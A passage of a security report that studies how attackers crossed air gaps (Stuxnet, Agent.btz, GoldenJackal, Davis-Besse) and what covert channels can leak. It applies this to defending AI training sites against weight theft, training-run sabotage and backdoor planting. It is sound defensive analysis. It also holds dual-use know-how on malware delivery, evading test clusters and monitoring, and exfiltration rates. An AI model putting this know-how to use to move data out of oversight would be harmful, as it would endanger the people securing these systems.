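Langner believes the attackers went through contractors, who had weaker security than the plant but regularly connected their laptops and USB drives to its equipment. The early version of Stuxnet depended on this kind of access because it could spread only through infected project files for the Siemens software, which someone had to open on a computer used to program the controllers.

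The later version of Stuxnet spread much more aggressively. It used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, including one that ran the malware from a USB drive without the user opening a program. Attackers had also stolen signing certificates from two hardware companies, which made some of its files look like legitimate drivers. Langner thought the more aggressive spreading might mean that the attackers had lost their direct route into the plant.

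Stuxnet recorded every computer it infected, and Symantec used these records to trace 12,000 infections back to five organizations with a presence in Iran. The attackers infected these organizations between June 2009 and May 2010, in one case within 12 hours of compiling the malware. At one organization, someone plugged the same infected USB drive into three computers.

Stuxnet could spread from these organizations across local networks until it reached a computer whose user carried drives or project files into the plant. Infected computers on the same network also shared updates, so a new version could reach machines that had no internet access. The malware contained the complete sabotage program from the start because the attackers could not expect to send commands to the last computer in the chain.

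Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet by the end of September 2010, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. Langner thought contractors who worked at Natanz had carried it to their other clients, some of whose networks may also have been air-gapped, and that it had spread abroad through private links between offices. He rejected the popular explanation that a programming error let it escape from Natanz onto the internet, because it never tried to infect random internet addresses.

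Reporters have given two accounts of who carried in the early version. In one of them, published in 2019, the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, had recruited an Iranian engineer. According to NL Times' summary of the story, *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), the AIVD set up two front companies, and the engineer got into Natanz several times as a technician for one of them. He collected information that the Americans and Israelis used to adapt the malware, then brought the malware in on a USB stick around September 2007. Four intelligence sources confirmed the Dutch role to *de Volkskrant*.

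In 2024 the same newspaper named a different man, Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who lived in Dubai and did business in Iran. DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that the newspaper spoke to dozens of people, including 19 who worked for the Dutch intelligence services. According to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*, one source said the malware was on a water pump that van Sabben installed at the plant.

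Langner objected that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet. Someone installing a pump might have brought a laptop or an infected project file, which would fit his analysis of the early version, but this is speculation. Michael Hayden, who led the CIA at the time, would not confirm the pump story because the information was still classified. The Dutch parliament's intelligence committee held an extra meeting on the subject in January 2024 and saw no reason to ask more questions, according to the Dutch House of Representatives (2025), which neither confirms nor refutes the report.

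It is therefore uncertain who the courier was in 2007, but both Dutch accounts and the evidence from the five infected organizations involve someone with a legitimate reason to work on the plant's equipment or to supply it.

### How much damage it did

Iran never let outsiders examine the controllers, so estimates of the damage rely on reports from international inspectors. Albright, Brannan and Walrond's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than 10 percent of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Up to 10 percent of IR-1 centrifuges could fail in a normal year, but these failures happened within a few months and mostly in one section of the plant.

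The analysts, from the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, thought Stuxnet was a likely cause of the centrifuge failures but could not prove it. The malware returned the motors to 1,064 hertz, and an official from a government that followed the program had separately said this was the IR-1's design frequency. The highest speed the malware set was also close to the speed at which the rotor would fly apart. But the analysts could not confirm that Natanz used the frequency converters Stuxnet looked for. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also have caused the failures, although that would not explain why they had worked for months before failing.

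Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". The head of the country's atomic energy agency said staff had caught the virus before it did any harm.

Estimates of the delay also vary. Langner put it at about two years, while *de Volkskrant* reported several years. The institute concluded in a February 2011 update, quoted by *Dawn*, that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the buildup of enriched uranium. Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock, so it could replace broken ones quickly. The loss of about 1,000 centrifuges is much better supported than the two-year delay, which is one expert's estimate.

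The cost of the operation is even less certain. *De Volkskrant* reported, citing a source, that Hayden had put it at $1 billion to $2 billion, which would match or exceed the budget in RAND's top class of attacks, but two prominent security researchers doubted the figure. Symantec estimated that the later version took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting managers and testers. That estimate leaves out the most expensive parts, such as spying on the plant and testing the attack. Langner thought the attackers must have built a working cascade for those tests and run it with real uranium gas.

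### Agent.btz and the Pentagon's limits on USB drives

Agent.btz, the worm that infected classified US military networks in 2008, was much simpler to deliver. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that someone had plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command, which directs American forces in the region, and spread undetected on both classified and unclassified systems.

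According to a Defense Department news story, the user was moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one. In the same story, Lynn says the department had not thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks. The worm also reached JWICS, the top-secret intelligence network, according to emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks*, which summarizes a *Washington Post* investigation.

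Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* reports that some insiders doubted this. Lynn also described the worm as "poised to deliver operational plans" to an adversary, which does not mean that it delivered any. Agent.btz may have got into the classified networks without getting secrets out.

The infection may have stolen nothing, but the Pentagon still needed nearly 14 months to remove the worm, in an effort called Operation Buckshot Yankee. The difficulty helped persuade the government to create US Cyber Command. An AI company that found similar malware on an isolated training network might have to stop work while it checked every machine, the stored checkpoints and the internal software mirror.

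The Defense Department banned flash drives in November 2008, according to the Associated Press (2010). It began allowing them again in limited circumstances on February 12, 2010. GCN (2010) reports that the government had to buy and own every drive. U.S. Strategic Command (2010) publicly corrected an article that said the ban was over and stressed that strict limits remained.

These limits did not stop Chelsea Manning from taking files off SIPRNet that same year. Manning described copying them to a CD labeled as Lady Gaga music, which a rule about USB drives did not cover. After the leak, a Pentagon memo of November 28 ordered staff to temporarily disable writing to any removable media on classified computers, according to eWeek. Also in November, the Committee on National Security Systems issued minimum standards in its *National Policy on Reducing the Risk of Removable Media* (2010).

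The ban on unapproved flash drives mainly keeps malware out. The write block stops people from copying data onto a disk, but computers can still read disks, so an infected one can still deliver malware. An isolated AI site would need both measures, though it could relax the write block at a few supervised machines.

### ESET's survey of 17 espionage tools

Besides Agent.btz and Stuxnet, attackers have used other malware against air-gapped networks. In 2021 the Slovak security company ESET published a study of 17 malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) used in such attacks over about 15 years. Four of the 17 came to light in the first half of 2020, according to Vumetric's *Researches Detail 17 Malicious Frameworks Used to Attack Air-Gapped Networks* (2021).

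ESET had discovered and analyzed three of the frameworks. Its researchers reexamined all 17 side by side to see what they had in common. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) covers only malware that set up a hidden, offline way for an isolated computer and the attacker to communicate.

All 17 frameworks were for espionage and used USB drives to carry data in and out. SecurityWeek reported that they all attacked Windows. At least 75 percent used malicious shortcut files or Windows's AutoRun feature, which can start a program when someone inserts a drive, according to Masterhacks' *Investigadores detallan 17 frameworks maliciosos utilizados para atacar redes*. ESET linked several to groups that work for governments.

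Some of these findings follow from how ESET chose its cases. ESET's definition excludes malware that crosses an air gap once, breaks something and sends nothing back, so the survey cannot show that sabotage is rarer than espionage. It also covers only malware that someone found. The consistent use of USB drives is more informative, because the definition allowed other methods, such as radio signals or sound.

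AI companies can take little reassurance from these tools' focus on Windows. Training clusters usually run Linux, so most of the tools would not work on them without changes. But staff may use Windows on their own computers, and a state that can spend years on an operation could also write Linux malware.

The survey does suggest some inexpensive defenses. Turning off AutoRun and patching the shortcut flaws would have blocked many of the known methods. But a patch can come long after attackers start using a flaw. Symantec found that other malware had used Stuxnet's shortcut flaw as early as November 2008, and Microsoft did not patch it until August 2010, so even an organization that installed every update immediately would have been vulnerable for more than 20 months.

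### GoldenJackal and the trips a drive has to make

A later case shows how a spy can operate a computer with no network connection. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems* (October 2024) describes how the espionage group GoldenJackal attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and again in 2021, and repeatedly attacked a government organization in Europe between May 2022 and March 2024.

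The embassy attack began on a computer with an internet connection. Malware on that computer copied itself to a USB drive and disguised the copy as a folder. An employee later plugged the drive into an isolated computer and clicked on the fake folder, which installed a program that ESET calls GoldenDealer. The program collected information about the isolated computer and saved it on the drive.

When the employee took the drive back to the connected computer, the malware on that computer sent the information to the attackers, who could then choose more programs for the isolated machine. The drive carried these in on its next trip, and GoldenDealer ran them without the employee having to click on anything again. One of the programs searched for files to steal, which the drive could carry out on a later trip.

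The attackers therefore needed the drive to go in and out of the air-gapped system twice before they had the documents, and they could not control the timing. If the employee moved files once a week, each exchange of instructions and results took at least a week. The method is slow but works well for diplomatic documents, which are small and may stay valuable for months.

GoldenJackal used a new set of tools against the European organization that divided the work among the infected machines. According to ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), some machines collected interesting files, others distributed files and instructions to the rest, and others sent stolen data out. This probably makes the operation harder to recognize, since no single computer shows all the suspicious behavior.

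ESET found it notable that one group had deployed two separate toolsets against air-gapped systems within five years. It is unclear who runs the group. SecurityWeek's *Cyberspies Target Air-Gapped Systems at European Government Organization* mentions small overlaps with Turla, a group linked to Russia, but these are weak evidence of a common operator.

### One way in, or a way in and out

Sabotage and espionage can use almost the same code. In 2011, researchers in Budapest found malware called Duqu. In *W32.Duqu*, Chien, OMurchu and Falliere judged it to be nearly identical to Stuxnet, except that its purpose was espionage. But sabotage and espionage place different demands on the attacker when the target is behind an air gap.

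| | Sabotage | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings the malware needs | One, inward | At least one inward and one outward |
| Contact with the attacker afterward | Not required | Required to deliver the stolen data |
| Main difficulty | Knowing the target well enough in advance | Getting enough data out unnoticed |
| Example | Stuxnet | GoldenJackal |

A data diode that only lets data in would have kept GoldenJackal from sending stolen files back out, provided that staff could not also carry drives out. It would not have stopped Stuxnet's sabotage program, which could have arrived through the diode in an infected project file.

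Sabotage depends on information that someone got out earlier. Stuxnet's developers needed detailed knowledge of the cascade layout, the controller models and how the valves worked. If the 2019 Dutch account is right, an engineer who had seen the equipment carried much of this information out of Natanz.

A saboteur with no communication channel out of the air-gapped network also loses control of the attack. Langner found that Stuxnet's operators could not turn off the code once it was on a controller. They could not see directly whether it was working, although they could read the inspectors' public reports. A state that sabotaged an AI training run might have to judge its success from a delayed release or a disappointing model. If it had planted a backdoor, it could learn more by trying the trigger once the company offered the model to customers.

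### Stealing a terabyte and corrupting a run

The tools in ESET's survey would be a poor way to steal a frontier model's weights. Suppose malware on an isolated network could hide 5 gigabytes of stolen data on an employee's USB drive at a time. Stealing 1 terabyte would take 200 trips, or about 40 weeks at one trip per working day. Under RAND's proposed limit of 50 gigabytes of outgoing data a month, the theft would take 20 months even if all the outgoing data were stolen.

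The malware would also have to reach both the weights and a computer where staff plug in drives. In the SL5 design, the weights stay in an enclave whose outgoing connection is deliberately slow. A thief who physically connected a drive to the right machine could copy them much faster. At 200 megabytes per second, a terabyte takes less than an hour and a half. Stopping such a thief, whether a malicious insider or a spy who had got into the building, calls for searches, locked ports and the two-person rule.

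Training methods are much more exposed to USB malware, because a drive could carry out a few megabytes of code and notes in a single trip, hidden among ordinary files. A ban on removing any drive that has entered would prevent this, as long as approved results went out over a separate link.

Corrupting a training run requires very little data to cross the air gap, and that data only has to go in, as training data and software already do. An infected library could introduce small errors while also sending normal values to the monitoring screens. The finished model might be slightly worse than expected, and the engineers might blame the data or the settings. Large training runs already suffer hardware failures and unexplained jumps in training error, so sabotage could go unnoticed among them, as it did among the centrifuge failures at Natanz.

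Malware that checks for the right equipment, as Stuxnet did, is a particular problem for a company that tests its software on a small copy of the cluster. The malware could count the chips and stay inactive below some number, much as Stuxnet required at least 33 frequency converters. Like the SolarWinds malware, it could also wait until a short test was over. Engineers could make the test machines report the size and date of a full training run, but sophisticated malware might notice other differences.

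Rehearsing this attack would be easier than rebuilding part of Natanz, because anyone with enough money can rent similar chips and install the same public libraries. The company's own training code would be harder to copy, and an attacker who didn't know it might cause a crash that engineers would investigate. This gives the company another reason to keep that code secret, even if it cares more about the weights.

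The operators at Natanz relied on readings that passed through the infected controllers. An AI company could avoid the same mistake by saving the inputs and results of randomly chosen training steps and recomputing those steps on machines that do not share the cluster's software. Checking 1 percent of the steps would take roughly 1 percent of the run's computing power. Different chips and software versions often produce slightly different results, so the company would have to allow some variation, and very small errors could go undetected. The method also would not catch poisoned data, since both systems would process it in the same way.

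Data centers have a close equivalent to the contractors' route into Natanz. Chipmakers, network suppliers and cooling companies send technicians to fix equipment, and their laptops may have been at another customer's site the day before. RAND's rule against plugging in outside devices would close this route. A less costly version would keep diagnostic laptops permanently inside for visiting technicians to use. The company would still need to inspect the diagnostic software, which would come from the same suppliers.

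## Unrecorded connections in industrial and nuclear plants

Stuxnet had to cross a real air gap to reach the centrifuges at Natanz. At many industrial plants an attacker may not need to, because someone has connected the control network to the outside without the managers' knowledge. An isolated AI site could lose its air gap in the same way, especially since its cooling and power equipment would need the same kinds of maintenance as an industrial plant's.

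### How an air gap disappears

An industrial plant usually has a control network, which runs the pumps, valves and turbines, and a business network, which handles email and accounts and connects to the internet. A new factory might keep the two apart at first. Then its managers want hourly production figures, and an engineer who is tired of copying them onto a USB drive runs a cable from a control-room server to the business network. The next year, a supplier offers faster repairs if it can monitor a turbine remotely, and installs a cellular modem. A contractor adds a router for a week of maintenance and forgets to remove it. A technician plugs a laptop that is still on the office Wi-Fi into a controller, which gives anyone who has hacked the laptop a path to the controller.

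Each connection has a sensible purpose, but the person who adds it may not know about the others, and the official network diagram still shows an air gap.

*Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* (Baylon, Brunt and Livingstone, 2015) describes similar habits in the nuclear industry. The 18-month study for Chatham House, a policy institute in London, drew on three expert roundtables and interviews with 30 practitioners. It found that network diagrams of nuclear sites frequently leave out connections. Even a spare part can add a connection without the contractor who installs it noticing, because a vendor may build Wi-Fi into a new version of a component but keep the old serial number.

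One interviewee described engineers at US plants plugging their own laptops into controllers for tests that could last 10 hours. Some left their laptops in the control room between tests, and the interviewee had seen other people use them to check email. In one case, an engineer's storage disk infected a turbine's controller and made the turbine spin too fast, until an automatic safety system intervened.

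The study is good evidence of how these connections arise, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Most examples come from anonymous interviewees, so readers can't check them. The acknowledgments also list employees of security companies, which benefit when plants worry about hacking. One interviewee claimed to have used a public search engine to find every internet-connected nuclear plant in France, but did not say whether the exposed systems controlled anything important.

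### The Slammer worm at Davis-Besse

In January 2003, the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's line. The plant's network was connected to the corporate network of its operator, FirstEnergy, so it was not air-gapped. A firewall separated the corporate network from the outside. The most detailed account is *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003), a notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees US reactors.

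Slammer attacked Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database software by sending 376-byte messages to random internet addresses. Any vulnerable server that received one became infected and began sending them too. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers didn't know about it. FirstEnergy's firewall blocked the type of message that Slammer used, so it should have protected the plant even without the patch.

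However, a consultant who supplied software to FirstEnergy had a T1 line (a leased telephone line for data) that connected to the corporate network behind the firewall. Slammer had infected a server at the consultant's company. When the consultant connected on January 25, the worm spread over the line to servers inside the network.

The worm's messages flooded the plant's network, and computers slowed down from the morning onward. At 4:50 p.m. operators lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which shows the reactor's most important readings. It was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, another monitoring system, which was unavailable for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The worm existed only in the server's memory, so staff could remove it by shutting the server down. They then patched the server and reconnected it.

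The infection did not endanger the plant, mainly because it didn't affect the systems that control the reactor and protect it in an emergency. NRC rules required safety-related systems to be isolated or able only to send data, according to a statement quoted by OODA Loop (2003). HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003) reports that the display system also had an analog backup that the worm could not infect. The reactor had no fuel in it, and the plant had been offline since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor's head.

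Edward Markey, a member of Congress, was not reassured. He pointed out in a letter to the NRC that the display system dated from the aftermath of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and that future worms would not be limited to reactors without fuel (Markey, 2003). He was right that it was luck that the reactor had no fuel, but the plant's control and protection systems had been deliberately separated, which would have helped a running plant too.

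In February 2002, almost a year before the infection, the NRC had warned plants about connections that bypass their defenses. FirstEnergy's IT staff handled the warning but didn't tell the plant's computer engineers, so the company could believe it had dealt with the problem while the line was still in place. According to Markey's letter, the NRC concluded that FirstEnergy had not broken any NRC requirements. FirstEnergy later began documenting all external connections and installed a firewall between the plant and the corporate network.

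In Baylon and colleagues' account, a subcontractor's engineer connected an infected home laptop to his company's network, which had an encrypted internet link to the plant. The NRC's account is probably more reliable, because the regulator wrote it that same year and Baylon and colleagues relied on a later source. In both accounts, the worm came in through a contractor's authorized connection.

### How many connections inspectors find

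In May 2011 Sean McGurk, who directed a cybersecurity center at the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his teams had never found a control network separated from the business network (transcript in House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011). The teams found an average of 11 direct connections between the two networks, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

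These figures come from a spoken answer, without published data behind them. McGurk did not define a direct connection, so his average of 11 may include firewalled links that the operator knew about. Extreme cases also raise the average. One plant with 250 connections adds 2.5 to the average of a group of 100, so a typical plant may have had fewer than 11. The assessments were voluntary, and his teams had done 75 in the past year. Companies that asked for help may have had worse security than others, or may have cared more about it.

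More recent evidence comes from internet scans for industrial equipment that responds. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, searched the records of Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. Two security companies, Censys and Bitsight, ran their own scans. Censys describes its scans in *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), and Umbelino (2026) describes Bitsight's in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*.

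| Count | Result | Method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | 68,243 devices | Shodan searches for 15 industrial protocols | Includes some decoys and misses devices with unusual settings |
| Censys | About 134,000 hosts in early 2026 | Scans for industrial services and tools | The owner is often impossible to identify |
| Umbelino | About 180,000 addresses a month in 2025 | Scans for 15 industrial protocols | A device that changes its address can count twice |

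The totals differ partly because the three sources covered different protocols and counted different things. None of them shows how many owners thought their equipment was isolated. The scans also miss private links, such as the consultant's line at Davis-Besse, so they are a poor measure of how many supposedly isolated networks have a hidden connection. They show that exposed industrial equipment is still common 15 years after McGurk's testimony. Censys found about 4 percent more of it than in 2024.

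About 70 percent of the hosts that Censys found were on consumer and mobile networks. Many industrial devices use cellular modems because they are in pump houses and other remote places, and the public records for these connections often name only the phone company. A researcher who discovers an exposed controller may therefore not know whom to warn.

In July 2026, attackers exploited such connections at American water utilities. They changed passwords to lock operators out of controllers and changed the controllers' addresses to disconnect them. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, according to the FBI (2026). Some had to run equipment by hand or tell customers to boil their water. CISA (2026) warned that the targets included modems that operators, suppliers or contractors had installed and that might not appear in any record. It advised even utilities with mature security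 programs to check their outside connections.

### One-way links and regular inspection

US nuclear regulators have responded by telling plants how to keep their most important systems separate. The draft of the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022) divides a plant's digital systems into levels and puts those needed for safety and security at Level 4. Data may flow only outward, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. Managers at a lower level can then see production figures, but nobody there can send a command back. The NRC (2023) has since issued the final version of the guide.

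The federal regulation behind the guide requires plants to protect these systems against cyberattack, but the guide is not binding. A plant can use another method if it can justify that method to the NRC. Software updates still have to be brought into these systems, and under the draft, staff must check that an update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it on the way.

Baylon and colleagues report that many nuclear plants use data diodes for these links, and consider the diodes nearly impossible to breach, except perhaps for a highly advanced state. But a diode protects only its own cable. If a contractor installs a modem next to it, traffic can bypass the diode, just as Slammer bypassed the firewall.

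For this reason, plants also need regular inspections. The draft guide calls for audits of critical digital equipment at least once a year or immediately after a major change, along with vulnerability scans. Markey's letter says that earlier NRC pilot studies at four of the country's 104 reactors, which included attempts to break in, found common weaknesses in how the networks were arranged.

Davis-Besse is some evidence that separation can work, since its control and protection systems kept working while the monitoring network failed. There is less evidence about how well plants have followed the stricter rules since then. The lack of public incidents proves little, because the industry rarely reports them. One person interviewed by Baylon and colleagues estimated that about 50 incidents had affected control systems at nuclear plants worldwide, of which only two or three were public.

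An AI company could inspect its own site by tracing every cable that crosses the perimeter, searching for radio signals, and checking phone bills for lines and modems that nobody has recorded. It could also set up a computer on the isolated network to regularly try sending a harmless message to an outside server. If a message arrived, the company would know that someone had created a connection. The test would miss a link that blocks ordinary traffic, so it could not replace the physical search.

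### What would want a connection in an AI data center

A large data center contains a lot of industrial equipment, and the people who maintain it have good reasons to want remote access. Most of their needs can be met in other ways.

| System | Why someone would want a connection | How to manage without one |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and power controls | A central team watches several sites at once | A control room on site, staffed day and night |
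| Suppliers' remote support | Specialists diagnose faults without traveling | Trained technicians and spare parts on site, with advice by phone |
| Chip telemetry (temperatures, errors and workload) | The company or chipmaker spots failing parts early | Analysis on internal servers, with short summaries approved for release |
| Badge system | Headquarters adds and removes staff at every site | A local database, with updates on disk and urgent removals by phone |
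| Coordination with the electricity grid | The grid operator asks the site to use less power | A phone call to the control room, or a simple electrical signal |

The company can make this easier by keeping the building's systems off the training network. Cooling equipment can measure its own water temperature, and power equipment can measure its own load, so neither needs data from the chips. If the company later decided it needed remote monitoring, the new link would lead to the pumps and not to the model weights.

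Someone who hacked the pumps could still stop a training run. Umbelino notes that BACnet, the most common protocol for controlling heating, cooling and lighting in buildings, traditionally doesn't verify who sent a message. Software for some backup batteries has a similar weakness that could let an attacker make computers shut down. Any link from the building's systems should therefore be one-way and carry data only outward, as at a nuclear plant. Detailed power readings might reveal something about the computation, so the company could send only hourly averages.

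An outward link would be much worse on the training network than in a nuclear plant, because the weights could leave through it. Nuclear operators mainly want to block incoming commands, but an AI company also has to keep its secrets from leaking.

Chip telemetry is the most dangerous item on the list for this reason. If 100,000 chips each sent 100 four-byte readings every 10 seconds, the stream would average 32 megabits per second. Malware that replaced the readings with pieces of a 1-terabyte model could send out the whole model in less than three days, and the traffic volume would look normal. A daily summary of 100 bytes per chip would total only 10 megabytes, which takes 80 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second. OpenAI still had an outside connection for performance measurements after it took its models offline, so real companies have this need.

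Suppliers' support would probably be the hardest to replace. A chipmaker's specialist can often find an unusual fault faster by looking at the machine than by listening to a technician describe it over the phone. Staff could review the relevant error logs and send them out, but a long outage would create pressure to make an exception. The company should also check new chillers and generators for built-in modems before installing them, because this equipment often sits outside the shielded rooms where the SL5 standard bans wireless devices.

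Grid operators may need a large site to reduce its power use within minutes. A phone call is usually fast enough if someone is always in the control room. For a faster response, the grid operator could control a switch with four positions, each for a different maximum power level. The site's equipment would read the position and slow the chips down to stay within that limit. The draft NRC guide lists such analog communication as one way to isolate digital systems. Someone who tampered with the switch could slow down training but could not send software through it.

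These substitutes have to be quick enough that people will use them. Baylon and colleagues report that managers at nuclear plants started connecting control systems to the internet partly because carrying data out on USB drives was slow and cumbersome. If an engineer at an AI company had to wait a week for a cooling report, she might eventually run her own cable. The company could reduce the temptation by automatically publishing the most common reports inside the site, and by giving every approved exception an end date and a named person to remove it.

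## Covert signals out of air-gapped computers and how much they can carry

A running computer gives off heat, light, sound and radio waves, and malware can vary these to send data to a nearby receiver. Searching an isolated site for forgotten cables and modems would not find this kind of link, known as a covert channel. Most covert channels are far too slow to carry a frontier model's weights, but many could carry an encryption key or a description of a training method.

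### How a computer can signal without a network

Much of the research comes from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) used a computer's memory as a radio transmitter. Data moving between the processor and the memory chips causes rapid changes in current, which produce radio waves. Guri's program encoded ones and zeros by alternating bursts of memory activity with pauses. A radio receiver a few meters away recorded the changes in signal strength, and software turned them back into data.

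A covert channel needs an infected computer, but *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) explains that a side channel does not, because it relies on what a machine gives off in normal operation. In 1985, for example, the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that a spy could reconstruct the picture on a screen from its radio emissions.

Radio offers the best combination of speed and range, and it passes through walls. *A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel Based on EM Emanations* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2022) describes BitJabber, a channel that uses radio waves from a computer's memory. It reached 300,000 bits per second with about 0.1 percent errors, and it worked through walls up to 15 centimeters thick. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make video cables emit signals that imitate LoRa, a long-range radio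 system for sensors and other small devices. Ordinary LoRa equipment picked up the signals from as far as 87.5 meters away outdoors, even though the cables had metal shielding.

Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through metal enclosures that stop radio waves, but they fade quickly with distance. The measurements in *ODINI* (2018) extend only to 1.5 meters. In *MAGNETO* (2018), a phone received 5 bits per second without errors only within about 3 centimeters of the computer.

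Some acoustic channels don't need a speaker. In *PIXHELL Attack*, Guri (2024) displayed striped patterns that made a screen's electrical components whine at chosen frequencies. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) instead used a computer's speakers to send sound near the upper limit of human hearing to a smartwatch.

Light can carry data quickly but needs a clear line of sight. *xLED* (2017) describes leaking data through the status lights on network equipment. In *LaserShark*, Kühnapfel, Preußler and colleagues pointed a laser at a device's built-in light, which let them send data in as well as out. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) switched USB devices on and off so that an observer could read the message from a mouse's light or a phone's charging symbol.

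Choi and colleagues also compare earlier work on sending data through heat and power lines. BitWhisper, from 2015, sent up to 8 bits per hour by warming a neighboring computer. PowerHammer varied a processor's workload so that a sensor on the electrical wiring could read the changes in current.

| Demonstration | Medium | Measured rate and distance | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitJabber (2022) | Radio | Up to 300,000 bits per second; maximum range about 6 m | Software-defined radio |
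| LaserShark (2021) | Light | 100,000 bits per second out and 18,200 in, at 25 m | Laser and light sensor |
| TEMPEST-LoRa (2025) | Radio | 21,600 bits per second at 10 m; 180 at up to 132 m | LoRa equipment; software-defined radio for the longest range |
| RAMBO (2024) | Radio | 1,000 bits per second at 3 m; 100 at 7 m | Software-defined radio |
| PowerHammer (2019) | Power line | 1,000 bits per second on the computer's own line; 10 at the building's main panel | Current sensor |
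| ODINI (2018) | Magnetic | 30 to 300 bits per second in theory, within 1.5 m | Magnetic sensor |
| SmartAttack (2025) | Sound | 5 to 50 bits per second at about 6 m | Infected smartwatch |
| PIXHELL (2024) | Sound | 5 to 20 bits per second at 2 m | Phone or laptop microphone |
| SPECTER (2026) | USB power | 0.2 to 1 bit per second | Charging phone, or someone who can see the device |
| BitWhisper (2015) | Heat | Up to 8 bits per hour at 40 cm | Neighboring computer |

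### What leaks in a second and what takes centuries

At 1,000 bits per second, sending a terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) would take about 254 years. A 10-kilobyte description of a training method, roughly 1,600 words, would take 80 seconds, and a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second.

| Channel, at its highest rate | 256-bit key | 10 kilobytes of notes | 1 terabyte of weights |
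|---|---|---|---|
| BitJabber | Under 0.001 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 10 months |
| TEMPEST-LoRa | 0.01 seconds | 4 seconds | 12 years |
| RAMBO | 0.26 seconds | 80 seconds | 254 years |
| PIXHELL | 13 seconds | 67 minutes | 12,700 years |
| SPECTER | 4 minutes | 22 hours | 254,000 years |
| BitWhisper | 32 hours | 14 months | 114 million years |

These times are for error-free transmission. In Guri's tests at 1,000 bits per second and 3 meters, 2 to 4 percent of the bits arrived wrong. At 3 percent, a 256-bit key would contain about eight errors, and even one makes it useless. But if the errors were independent, the malware could send seven copies and the receiver could take the majority value for each bit. The receiver would then get the correct key more than 99 percent of the time, and the transmission would still take less than two seconds.

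Stealing the weights this way is barely practical even with the fastest channel. The thief would have to keep a receiver within about 6 meters of an infected machine for 10 months, with the signal running constantly. Someone with that access could probably copy a drive instead.

A leaked key is dangerous if the thief can also get the data it unlocks. In the SL5 design, staff carry weights between sites on encrypted disks. Someone who secretly copied such a disk would have a terabyte of data they couldn't read until they got the key, which a covert channel could leak in a fraction of a second. A company can largely prevent this by keeping its keys in tamper-resistant hardware that never reveals them to the computer's software, so that malware can't read them and send them out.

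Training methods are harder to protect because researchers need to read and edit the code on ordinary computers. The bandwidth cap on a Weight Enclave would not protect them from a covert channel, which doesn't use the capped connection. Several of these channels could send the most important ideas behind a new method in one night.

An inward channel could help with sabotage by letting attackers update their malware or turn it off, which Stuxnet's operators could not do once their code was on a controller. At *LaserShark*'s inward rate, a 1-megabyte program would take about seven minutes to arrive.

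### How far to trust the demonstrations

No public investigation appears to have documented malware using one of these channels to steal data in a real attack. All 17 espionage frameworks in ESET's survey used USB drives instead. Guri, citing ESET's work, suggests that attackers might turn to covert channels where organizations ban USB drives. The lack of cases is only moderate evidence that spies don't use these channels, because a radio signal leaves no record unless someone is listening. Investigators who recovered the malware could still find the code that sent the signal.

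Soviet intelligence hid radio transmitters in typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow in the 1970s and 1980s. A purpose-built transmitter can be much stronger than a computer's stray emissions, but someone has to install it, so an AI company has reason to inspect equipment before it enters the secure area.

The published experiments all start with malware already installed on the isolated machine, although getting it there is the hardest step. Most used desktops or laptops in laboratories and offices. Guri tested RAMBO on three desktop computers. In Choi and colleagues' radio test, the antenna touched the USB cable. They also tried to signal with five kinds of USB accessories, but none worked on the Linux desktop.

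The smartwatch experiments show that the channel can work, but they are a poor guide to how reliable it would be. Guri reports that a laptop sending 50 bits per second failed completely at 8 meters but made no errors at 9 meters. Nearly all the intermediate error rates are multiples of 1/24, so each figure may come from a single message of about 24 bits.

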